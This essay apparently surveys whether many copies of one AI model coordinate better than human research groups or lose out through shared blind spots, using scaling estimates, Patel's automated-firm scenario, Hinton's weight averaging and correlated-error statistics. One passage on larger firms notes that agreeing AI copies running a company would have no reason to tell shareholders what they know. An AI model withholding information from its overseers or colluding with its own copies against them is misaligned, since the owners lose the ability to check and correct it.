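# Coordination advantages and diversity costs of running copies of one AI model

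## What it means to run copies of one model

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Once training has fixed the weights, a company can load the same weights onto as many computers as it has and run a separate process on each. Each process is a copy, or instance, of the model. A copy becomes an agent when someone gives it a task, some tools (such as a code editor or access to a computing cluster) and a loop in which it acts and sees the results.

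AI companies already use agents for much of their own research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August the figure was 26%. If this continues, a company could staff whole research programmes with copies of one model. A thousand copies might do as much research as a thousand human researchers, more because they work together more easily, or far less because they keep having the same ideas.

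The number of copies could be very large, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the hardware needed to train a leading model of that time could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. This number grows with the training hardware. Under the standard scaling rules, a developer with Z times as much computing power for training makes the model √Z times as big and uses √Z times as much data. Each copy then takes √Z times as much computing power to run, so the larger hardware can run √Z times as many copies. For example, a hundredfold increase in training hardware gives ten times as many copies.

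Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, a single developer's hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. This assumes that running the systems takes about as much compute as it does today. The estimate also depends on how much thinking each copy needs. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first capable systems might take thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would match only a few thousand experts. Reducing the compute needed to run each copy would solve that problem, but it would not stop copies from repeating each other's work.

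### What copies share and where they differ

Copies of a model share the same weights, so they share everything learned in training, including factual knowledge, skills and default habits. A research model's habits include which methods it tries first, which explanations of a failed experiment it rates as likely, and how good a result must be before it reports it. Shared starting beliefs and habits like these are called correlated priors. They make copies tend towards the same ideas and the same mistakes.

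Copies of one model can have different tasks, tools and contexts. A copy's context is the information it has in view while it works, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the record of what it has done so far. For example, a copy that has spent a day on a failing experiment has a record of that work that a newly started copy lacks. A company can also train some copies further on different data, which makes their weights different.

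The company also chooses when to copy the model. Eth and Davidson point out that an AI system could draw up a research plan before copying itself, which would help the copies coordinate as they carry it out. These copies would share a context as well as weights, so they would need no briefing, but they would also inherit any errors in the plan.

Even two copies with the same prompt can give different answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *s* for every possible next token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

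p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. T is a setting called the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose, to simplify, that a copy has three possible first experiments to propose, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 2 they are about 51%, 31% and 19%. The chosen token joins the context and influences every later step, so one different word near the start can lead to a different project. Outputs can still differ when the program always takes the highest-scoring token, because computers round their sums. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with how a server groups its requests, and this can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

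This randomness adds only limited variety, because copies with the same prompt draw from the same probabilities. Of 1,000 copies in the example at temperature 1, about 665 would propose the same first experiment, and any two copies would agree about half the time. An idea that the model gives almost no probability will rarely appear, however many copies the company runs.

### What human research groups pay to work together

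Human groups have the opposite problem. Their members differ without anyone arranging it, but getting them to work together takes time and effort, which is the group's coordination cost. A group has to find people, persuade them to join and train them. Part of what an experienced researcher knows is tacit, meaning that she can use it but cannot fully write it down. For example, an engineer may see from the first hours of a training run that it will fail but be unable to say exactly how she knows, so newcomers learn this by working beside her. People also have their own aims, such as credit, promotion or the success of a favourite theory, which can conflict with the group's aims. They duplicate work because nobody knows everything that colleagues are doing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that machine learning researchers have to choose between research directions and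 coordinate with other teams, often while waiting days for an experiment to finish.

Economists have a compact way to represent part of it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and Ȧ is the rate at which it improves. L is the number of researchers, δ is each researcher's productivity, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, covers losses from duplication and poor coordination. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 0.75.

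Copies avoid some of these problems. Nobody has to recruit them, and they all share the same knowledge from training, including tacit knowledge. But because they think alike, they may be more likely to pick the same project and duplicate each other's work.

Research groups have long had to divide their effort between exploration, trying new approaches, and exploitation, refining those already known to work. A group that only explores never gets the full benefit of what it finds, while one that only exploits may spend years improving a method that a better one would have replaced. If it settled on that method before trying the alternatives, it has converged prematurely. Correlated priors mostly affect exploration. If there are ten untried methods, each with an independent 5% chance of being a breakthrough, ten copies testing one method each have about a 40% chance of finding at least one breakthrough,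 but the chance is only 5% if they all favour the same method and test it.

### Ava and her copies

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum put the disagreement in terms of a single imaginary researcher. Kirk-Giannini (2025), a philosopher at Rutgers University, asked in a forum post, *Rebooting the singularity*, for feedback on a paper co-written with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, who also worked with Eth. The paper defends the singularity hypothesis, which predicts a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research.

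A commenter objected to the paper's default assumption that the number of "AI researchers" grows in proportion to computing power. The commenter wrote that doubling a chatbot's thinking time or training does not make its results twice as good, because steady gains in accuracy take exponential increases in computing power. The commenter also argued that running two AI systems in parallel is not like hiring two people, because the systems are identical clones and lack the new ideas, training and background that each new person brings.

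Kirk-Giannini answered that accuracy on one task was the wrong comparison, because duplicated AI researchers would work on many tasks in parallel. Kirk-Giannini then proposed a thought experiment in which a machine can make any number of copies of Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher at a top laboratory. The question is how the research effort of n copies, weighted by quality, would compare with that of n additional engineers hired instead. The copies would arrive with no new ideas or training, but Kirk-Giannini did not expect this to limit them much, because engineers can and do retrain and come up with new ideas. Hiring draws on a fixed pool of talent, so the more engineers a laboratory hires, the further the average new hire falls below Ava in ability.

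The commenter accepted that a couple of extra Avas would contribute roughly in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns after that. The commenter said a large software company that replaced all its engineers with Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". Her blind spots and biases would be everywhere and make the company brittle. The commenter argued that scientific progress comes more often from collaboration and fierce disagreement than from a lone genius, and asked whether five instances of ChatGPT generating ideas for a research project would produce final ideas five times as good.

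The two sides were partly measuring different things. A thousand copies of Ava can split up a laboratory's thousand separate problems, if they are of a kind she handles well, and it hardly matters that the copies think alike. But when the laboratory needs one good idea for one hard problem, the thousandth copy adds little unless she tries something the others have not. AI research includes both kinds of work, and neither side estimated the proportions.

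Much also depends on Kirk-Giannini's premise that copies can retrain. A human Ava who spent two years in another field would come back a somewhat different researcher. The equivalent for copies of a model is a different context or further training, and how much either changes the model's habits is an empirical question.

### The exponent gamma

In the exchange the disagreement comes down to a quantity called gamma (γ). The paper's default is γ = 1, which means that the number of AI researchers grows in direct proportion to effective compute. Effective compute for running models is the computing power available for that purpose multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines it. If each copy needs a fixed amount, the number of copies n rises in step with effective compute, and gamma works as an exponent on n:

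effort = n^γ

Effort here is in units of one researcher. Small changes in gamma matter a great deal when n is large.

| Copies | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 501 | 178 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 251,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 |

Kirk-Giannini conceded that γ = 1 is not a conceptual truth, but was confident that it is approximately right for AI researchers with human-level flexibility. The commenter gave no number, and no single exponent quite fits the view that the first few copies contribute fully and later ones much less. The formula for the effective number of independent researchers, which levels off at a ceiling, fits that view better.

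Gamma is easy to confuse with Ord's lambda. Gamma converts copies into an equivalent number of researchers, and lambda converts researchers into progress. The Ava argument applies only to gamma. If it succeeds, a thousand copies are worth about a thousand hires, but a thousand hires may still interfere with each other's work. A modeller who thinks that copies duplicate work more than people do can lower either exponent, but lowering both for that reason would count the duplication twice.

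In a toy model by Eth and Davidson, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so that the same hardware can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Eth and Davidson assume that all the copies are equally productive, so the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If total output instead grows as the number of copies raised to the power gamma, and gamma is 0.5, two copies write only 1.4 papers a month between them and four copies write two. The doublings then take 2, 2.1 and 2.25 months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up when gamma is above about 0.58 and slows down when it is below that.

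That threshold depends on how quickly ideas run out. If r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, progress accelerates only if gamma is greater than 1/r. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, which would put the threshold between about 0.53 and 0.83. The estimates are very uncertain, and the data behind them come from a time when people did nearly all of the research. Still, gamma would not have to fall very far below 1 to change the forecast.

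People take roughly three positions on this trade-off. Some think copies avoid most of the time and effort that human groups put into coordination, so an organisation of copies, such as the fully automated firm that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described, would outperform a human one. Others think identical researchers bring too few ideas and share too many blind spots, so each further copy soon adds little. Still others think a company can create diversity among identical researchers by giving them different contexts, tasks, starting directions or further training.

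## The case that copies avoid the costs of human coordination

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes an imagined company in which AI systems do every job, from answering customers to running the business. Patel thinks that people who forecast the effects of human-level AI focus too much on how clever each system will be. In his view, they overlook the advantages that a group of systems would have simply because a firm can copy and merge software. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay is about future systems that can do almost anything a person can, so the failings of today's agents are not direct evidence against it.

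Most of these claims are older than useful language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, wrote about emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, considered digital minds of any kind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed easy duplication, common goals and shared memories among the advantages that machine minds would have over brains. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes an economy of emulations, or ems, in which copies of a few very productive people do most of the work.

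### Hiring and training

Sotala notes that a person usually takes two or three decades to become productive, and that raising a child to 18 in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000. Once a digital mind exists, making another copy costs only as much as the hardware to run it.

Patel imagines Google running a million copies of an AI system as good as Jeff Dean, one of the company's best-known engineers. Google could train that system far more thoroughly than any person because it would pay for the training only once. Training that cost $1 billion would come to $1,000 per copy. Patel suggests that each copy could then have the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field and know every system Google uses.

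A firm could also copy whole teams. People who work well together have usually spent months learning each other's strengths, and a company that wants a second such team has to start again. Patel proposes taking a small team that has already succeeded, such as SpaceX's early staff, and having copies of it work on a thousand projects at once.

A person's output varies a great deal with tiredness, boredom and distraction, so Shulman proposed copying workers at their best moments. The owner of an emulation could save its state when it was rested and had just learned what a job required, start a new copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Copying would also allow controlled experiments in education, in which thousands of copies would learn the same subject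 by different methods and the best performers would become the template for the next generation.

Language models do not get tired, but a company can likewise copy one that has already read the right files.

Copying saves the most when new work resembles old work. A team that built a good rocket company may be the wrong team for a drug company, and a thousand copies of it would be unsuited for the same reasons. The copies also have to be cheap to run. Patel expects an extra copy of a top engineer to cost pennies, but also suggests that a firm like Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for its AI chief executive. The cost of filling a job would depend on how much computing it needs, and some jobs would still be very expensive.

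### Conflicting aims

Managers spend much of their time making sure that other people do what the company needs. Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A person working on another's behalf may have different aims and may know things the other does not. Sotala, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, describes a further problem in large groups. Each member's contribution makes almost no difference to whether the group gets something that benefits everyone, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. For example, everyone in a research company gains from well-documented code, but writing the documentation rarely earns anyone a promotion.

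In the firm Patel describes, copies of one AI would do all the managing. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee about 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and review every change to the code. Patel argues that this would remove the principal-agent problem inside the company, because every employee would work only towards the company's profits. Every employee would also have the judgment to see what matters most. A research company could have its best research lead assess every experiment, though if that lead had a mistaken view of the field, no other manager would be there to disagree.

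This argument assumes that the copies share aims as well as weights. Two copies of a selfish person have identical characters, but each would want the last place in a lifeboat for itself. Sotala acknowledges that uploads (emulations of existing people) might cooperate no better than people do now. Perfect cooperation would require minds that lack self-interest, or that accept being deleted as long as other copies carry on.

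Shulman describes how a group, which he calls a superorganism, might get such minds. Its founders would choose people willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. They would put copies of an emulation through psychological tests and staged situations to determine its loyalties. Every new copy made from the saved version would then start with motives the group had already tested. Experience might change those motives, so the group would delete each copy after a limited time and replace it with a fresh one.

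In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that shared values would achieve so much. People who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly, because they have to work out who will do what. Hanson expected copies of one highly trained em to coordinate only "a bit better" because they shared values, and thought contracts, property rights and trade could already provide most of the gains Shulman described. Hanson also pointed out that species and human organisations have often achieved strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. This is weaker evidence about copies, because neither evolution nor human institutions could start again each morning with the same tested mind.

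Hanson's objection to resetting itself is harder to answer. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved version would therefore lose much of what its members had learned. That version might be the best on average but worse at each job than a specialist. A company that resets its AI researchers to keep their aims fixed needs some other way to preserve their discoveries.

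### Explaining and passing on knowledge

People often misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same words. Sotala expects copies to need less explanation, since their concepts would be very similar. Patel goes further and expects copies to communicate through latent representations, the internal numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. Copies would not have to put ideas into words or interpret them, so there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In a footnote, however, Patel considers that it might help to keep messages in discrete tokens, which need not be human words, because a narrow channel forces the sender to work out what is important.

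Patel also imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", that continually sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. A human chief executive sees only filtered reports and a few meetings, but the central AI could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, through written summaries, latent representations or direct changes to its weights. Bostrom earlier described a simpler version, in which a billion copies regularly synchronise their databases so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. In Sotala's version, one mind masters a skill and passes it to the others as a self-contained module, which works only if the skill can be separated from the rest of the mind.

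Patel expects this to speed up innovation as well as save time. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes much of the difference in innovation between societies to how freely ideas spread among people. Patel adds that larger populations have historically produced more ideas. A firm with millions of AI workers that shared everything would have both advantages, although those historical populations were made up of different people rather than copies of one person.

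Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has given the best-known argument about how fast copies could share knowledge. As Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. Suppose that *n* copies start with the same weights, *w*. Each copy studies its own data and computes a change, Δw, that would improve its performance on those data. All the copies then make the same average change:

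w_new = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n

The copies now have identical weights again, so they can repeat the process with new data, and each benefits from data that only the others have seen. Brains cannot do this, because one brain's connection strengths are useful only with that brain's own neurons. A student instead has to learn to produce the same answers as the teacher, which Hinton describes as "a slow and painful process".

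In an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?*, Hinton estimated that copies with a trillion weights share about a trillion bits each time they exchange their weight changes. A person conveys perhaps 100 bits in a sentence, or about ten bits a second at best. By these figures, one exchange between copies carries as much information as ten billion sentences, which would take a person more than 3,000 years to say.

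These figures compare how much information passes, not how much anyone learns from it. Many of the trillion bits may be noise or repeat what the other copies have found. A short sentence can also teach a lot to someone who knows the background. Hearing that "the test data leaked into the training set" might save a colleague a month. Hinton is also describing a way to train a model, whereas agents usually work with fixed weights and share their findings as text.

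Hinton expects sharing to matter more as agents begin to act in the real world. A computer can process images very quickly, but it cannot speed up a person who is slow to reply or an experiment that takes a day. If a thousand copies each watch a different day-long experiment and can pool what they learn, each copy gains, in one day, experience that would take a human researcher nearly three years to get. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*, this superiority at sharing persuaded Hinton that digital intelligence is probably better than ours and made him worry about it.

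The argument depends on copies being able to share information and skills easily and accurately. Sotala acknowledges that better communication, skill transfer and perfect cooperation all rely to some degree on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. If they are not, copies may have to write reports for each other as people do, although they could still write and read them faster.

### Larger firms and the need for an outside check

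If copies remove so many internal costs, companies might become much larger. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because buying each piece of work on the market involves the costs of finding suppliers, bargaining and making contracts, and a company avoids some of these by employing people. Running a company also has costs, so a company grows until doing one more task inside costs as much as buying it from outside.

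Patel argues that AI firms will have much lower internal costs, since sending internal states to an exact copy of oneself would be among the best ways to communicate. Patel also cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who observed that excellent companies cannot clone themselves and take over the economy because they consist of people, who cannot be copied. An AI firm could reproduce by copying its staff, along with their working habits and knowledge of the business.

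Easier communication between copies could also lower the cost of dealing with outsiders. Two companies that rent the same model would both use copies of it, and those copies could understand each other as easily across company boundaries as within them. By Coase's argument, companies grow only if their internal costs fall further than the costs of buying from outside. Whether that happens would depend less on how well copies communicate than on barriers between companies, such as trade secrets and competing interests.

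Patel does not think one giant firm must take over the economy, because a company's internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. Planning inside a firm can be more efficient than competition in the short run, but a very large firm's plans may drift away from what customers want. If a thousand copies share a mistaken belief about customers, their agreement won't correct it, but falling sales eventually will. For a research group, the outside measure is usually an experiment. Copies that wrongly expect a change to make a program faster will find out when they run it, but they have no similarly quick way to test whether a research direction will prove useful in five years.

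Patel also expects one principal-agent problem to get worse. The AI systems running a firm would know almost everything about it, while its shareholders would know as little as they do now. Shared aims among the copies would not help shareholders whose aims were different. In a human company, some employee might object and tell the shareholders, but copies that all agreed with each other would have no reason to.

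### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) offers some evidence of how much these advantages might be worth. It reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much research labour. The company would have enough extra computing power to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

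Forethought summarised the answers as progress 2 to 20 times as fast as usual, with great uncertainty. Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. The interviewers also asked how much a company would gain from allocating workers and processors better between teams, which is one aim of coordination.

| Researcher | Overall progress | Project speed-up from better allocation |
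|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 years | 20% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | About as much as removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 10 to 100 times, very uncertain |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 years | Little effect |
| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 years | 5% |

The researchers' estimates of the gain from better allocation ranged from almost nothing to a hundredfold. One researcher expected large gains because human companies communicate poorly, their executives hold up the flow of information, and some of their teams do work of doubtful value. AI workers might avoid these problems by having many more supervisors, or through advantages people lack, such as shared weights. But this researcher also suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies manage to run despite these problems.

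Another interviewee warned that research might be hard to divide. Extra workers could create more work for each other, for example by having to review each other's code, and a project could slow down as it added engineers. Shared weights might make the reviews quicker, but they would not help when one step needs the result of another. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Sotala discusses in connection with faster hardware, shows how much this matters. If a fraction *f* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest cannot, the job goes faster by a factor of

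1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of a project can be divided, a thousand copies finish it about 20 times as fast as one, and adding more would never make it more than 20 times as fast. This limit holds even if the copies communicate perfectly and never disagree.

The interviewers found their five subjects through their own professional networks, and five people are too few to settle how much coordination is worth. The scenario also gives the company more variety than copies of a single model would have. A company with 1,000 employees would get 30,000 AI researchers copied from 1,000 different people, each with their own training and ideas.

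## The case that identical researchers bring too few ideas

If all 30,000 researchers in that scenario were copies of one person, a company that asked them all whether an experiment was worth running would learn much less than if it asked 30,000 different people. The copies would tend to overlook the same things. Statisticians worked out long ago how to calculate how much less the company would learn.

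### The effective number of opinions

Suppose that *n* copies each estimate the same quantity, such as how much a new training method will improve a model, and that the company averages their answers. Let σ² be the variance of each copy's error and *r* the correlation between any two copies' errors. If *r* is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1 they are identical. The variance of the average includes each copy's own variance and a contribution of rσ² from each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of copies:

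variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be as accurate as the *n* copies:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the effective number of opinions, *m*, which cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.1, 1,000 copies are worth about 9.9 independent estimates, and no number of copies is worth more than 10.

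| Copies | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

The ceiling exists because the copies have some errors in common. Averaging cancels the errors specific to each copy but leaves the shared ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such ceilings "tend to be remarkably low".

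Voting has the same problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the same factor, 1 + (n − 1)r, in the variance of the share of voters who are right. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 60% chance of picking the better of two experiments. If they chose independently, the majority would almost never be wrong. With a correlation of 0.1 between their votes and a roughly bell-shaped spread, it would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

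Human experts' judgments are also correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures overstate how far the experts shared errors, since forecasters who all correctly expect a good year will also agree. Still, a company should compare its copies with human colleagues who went to similar universities and read the same papers, not with perfectly independent researchers.

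Copies of small language models seem to provide very few independent opinions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 open models in groups of up to 30 copies. On mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, they calculated that 30 copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. On Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, about 87% of the squared error was common to all copies of a model, so averaging their answers reduced the typical error by only about 6%.

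*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), by the same two researchers, fits a more general formula to groups of copies that debate their answers. Depending on the questions, the ceiling was between 1.2 and 1.8 for a model with 7 billion weights and between 1.0 and 1.3 for a version with 32 billion. A commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did no better than the larger version. All of these tests have known answers, and the models are much weaker than those a company would now use for research.

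### Searches and separate tasks

The formula applies when a group combines many answers to one question into a single answer. It does not apply to a search that needs only one success. If each copy has a chance *p* of finding the solution to a problem, and the copies' attempts vary independently, the chance that at least one of *n* copies finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy has an independent chance *p* of solving a problem, and *p* is one in a thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies will solve it. If *p* is one in a million, the chance is 0.1%. Running many copies helps a great deal with problems that the model occasionally solves, but hardly at all with problems that need an idea it almost never has. A group of different people is more likely to solve the second kind, because an idea that one of them would almost never have may be obvious to another.

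Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of a model can produce right answers that a vote among them misses. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a single copy was right 29.7% of the time, while at least one of 30 copies was right on 47.1% of the problems. But choosing the most common answer gained only 1.3 percentage points when the group grew from two copies to 30, because the most common answer was often the model's usual mistake. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning. The two that reasoned first gained more from voting, 7.2 and 2.8 points across all the tests.

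A research group can often do better than vote on proposals by running an experiment to find out which one works. But it can't run every experiment, so it still has to combine its members' opinions to decide which ones should get computing time.

The formula is also irrelevant when copies work on separate problems, as many of Ava's copies would.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that it can be a mistake to prefer a thousand copies of the best researcher to a thousand weaker but more varied people.

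In their model, a problem has a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one is best. A solver starts from some solution, looks for improvements in its own way, and stops when it finds none. Solvers in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, so the group gets stuck only where every member would. Hong and Page make four assumptions:

- A solver never ends up with a worse solution than it started with, and gains nothing by repeating its own search.
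- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

A small example has four designs, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two solvers. The table gives the value of the design each solver ends with.

| | Start at 1 | Start at 2 | Start at 3 | Start at 4 | Average |
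|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Solver B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 |
| A and B together | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Solver A is much better than solver B, but ten copies of A still get stuck at the design worth 3. Suppose a company has 100 applicants, about half of them copies of A and half copies of B. If it hires the ten with the highest scores, it gets ten copies of A, which average 3.75. If it hires ten at random, it has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one of each, and a group with both always finds the best design.

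The general proof works the same way. A large enough random group almost certainly contains every type of solver, so it finds the best solution. If the pool of applicants is large enough, the top scorers are all copies of the single best solver and do no better together than one of them alone.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which they placed 2,000 solutions on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths, between 1 and 12, and moved whenever one of those steps led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 and groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. With step lengths of up to 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing solvers at random added variety with very little loss of ability.

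### Thompson's criticism and the replies

Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, rejected nearly all of this in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem is false as written. If two solutions have the same value, a solver stuck at one may be able to move only to the other, which is no improvement. Adding the condition that no two solutions have equal values makes the theorem true.

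Thompson considers the repaired theorem trivial. Hong and Page assume that no solver always succeeds alone, and their other assumptions imply that all the solvers together always succeed. A group containing every solver therefore beats many copies of one solver.

Thompson also argued that the theorem cannot guide hiring, because an employer would need large numbers of clones of each applicant. Thompson considered it artificial to assume that copies achieve no more than one solver, since this rules out any sensible division of work. Ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people probably would not do.

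An AI company, however, can run many copies of one model, like the identical copies that make up the losing group in the proof. The assumption about repeated searches fits less well, because the theorem describes copies that all get stuck in the same place. When one copy of a language model gets stuck, a second might make progress because it samples different words or has not seen the failed attempts. How closely real copies resemble those in the theorem is an empirical question.

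Thompson's last objection was that the simulation shows the value of randomness, not diversity. When Thompson reran it with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, those groups did worse than the median random group. This may be partly because the measure treats solvers with step lengths of (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both try the same three steps.

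Some philosophers have defended a more modest reading of the theorem. Conor Mayo-Wilson takes Hong and Page to have shown only that "choose the best individuals" is not true by definition. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. But *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of the simulations and concludes that they give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. One reason for doubt is that neighbouring solutions on the circle have unrelated values. When later simulations gave similar solutions similar values, groups of the best solvers did better, although enlarging the pool of search methods could restore the advantage of diverse groups. Research is closer to these later simulations, because a small change to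 a good method usually gives another fairly good method.

The theorem also assumes that a group keeps every improvement a member finds. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that this requires an effective way of combining the members' work, which Hong and Page leave unspecified. Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments suggest that the choice of method matters a great deal. A team of five different models that voted on mathematics and knowledge questions scored 83.2%, well above its members' average but below the 86.8% of its strongest member, which the weaker majority could outvote. On Fermi problems, where the group averaged estimates with different errors, five small models from different developers did better than five copies of the best of them. They were off by an average factor of about 28, compared with about 50 for the copies.

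### When everyone uses the same ranking

A model could be more accurate than any alternative and still make a group's choices worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in a random order, and each can either rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

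Suppose two firms hire in turn from three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. The first firm's hire is then worth 1.43 on average. The second firm's hire is worth 1.00 on average if it takes the next person on the same list, and 1.05 if it makes its own equally accurate list and takes the highest-ranked person still available. The separate list does better because it gives the second firm a better chance of hiring the best candidate when the first firm has wrongly passed them over.

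Both firms then get access to an algorithm that puts the best candidate first 59% of the time. Each firm gains by using it, whatever the other does. But when both use it, their two hires are worth 2.47 in total, compared with 2.48 if both used their own rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

They prove that the paradox can arise whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is better on average than its second candidate. The other is that a firm that chooses second does better if its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions hold for some common models of ranking errors but not for all. In the Plackett–Luce model, for example, a firm picks each remaining candidate with a probability proportional to exp(θx), where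 x is the candidate's true value and θ the accuracy of the ranking, and sharing a ranking does no harm. A language model chooses words by a similar formula, but it uses its own scores in place of true values, so every copy shares any errors in those scores.

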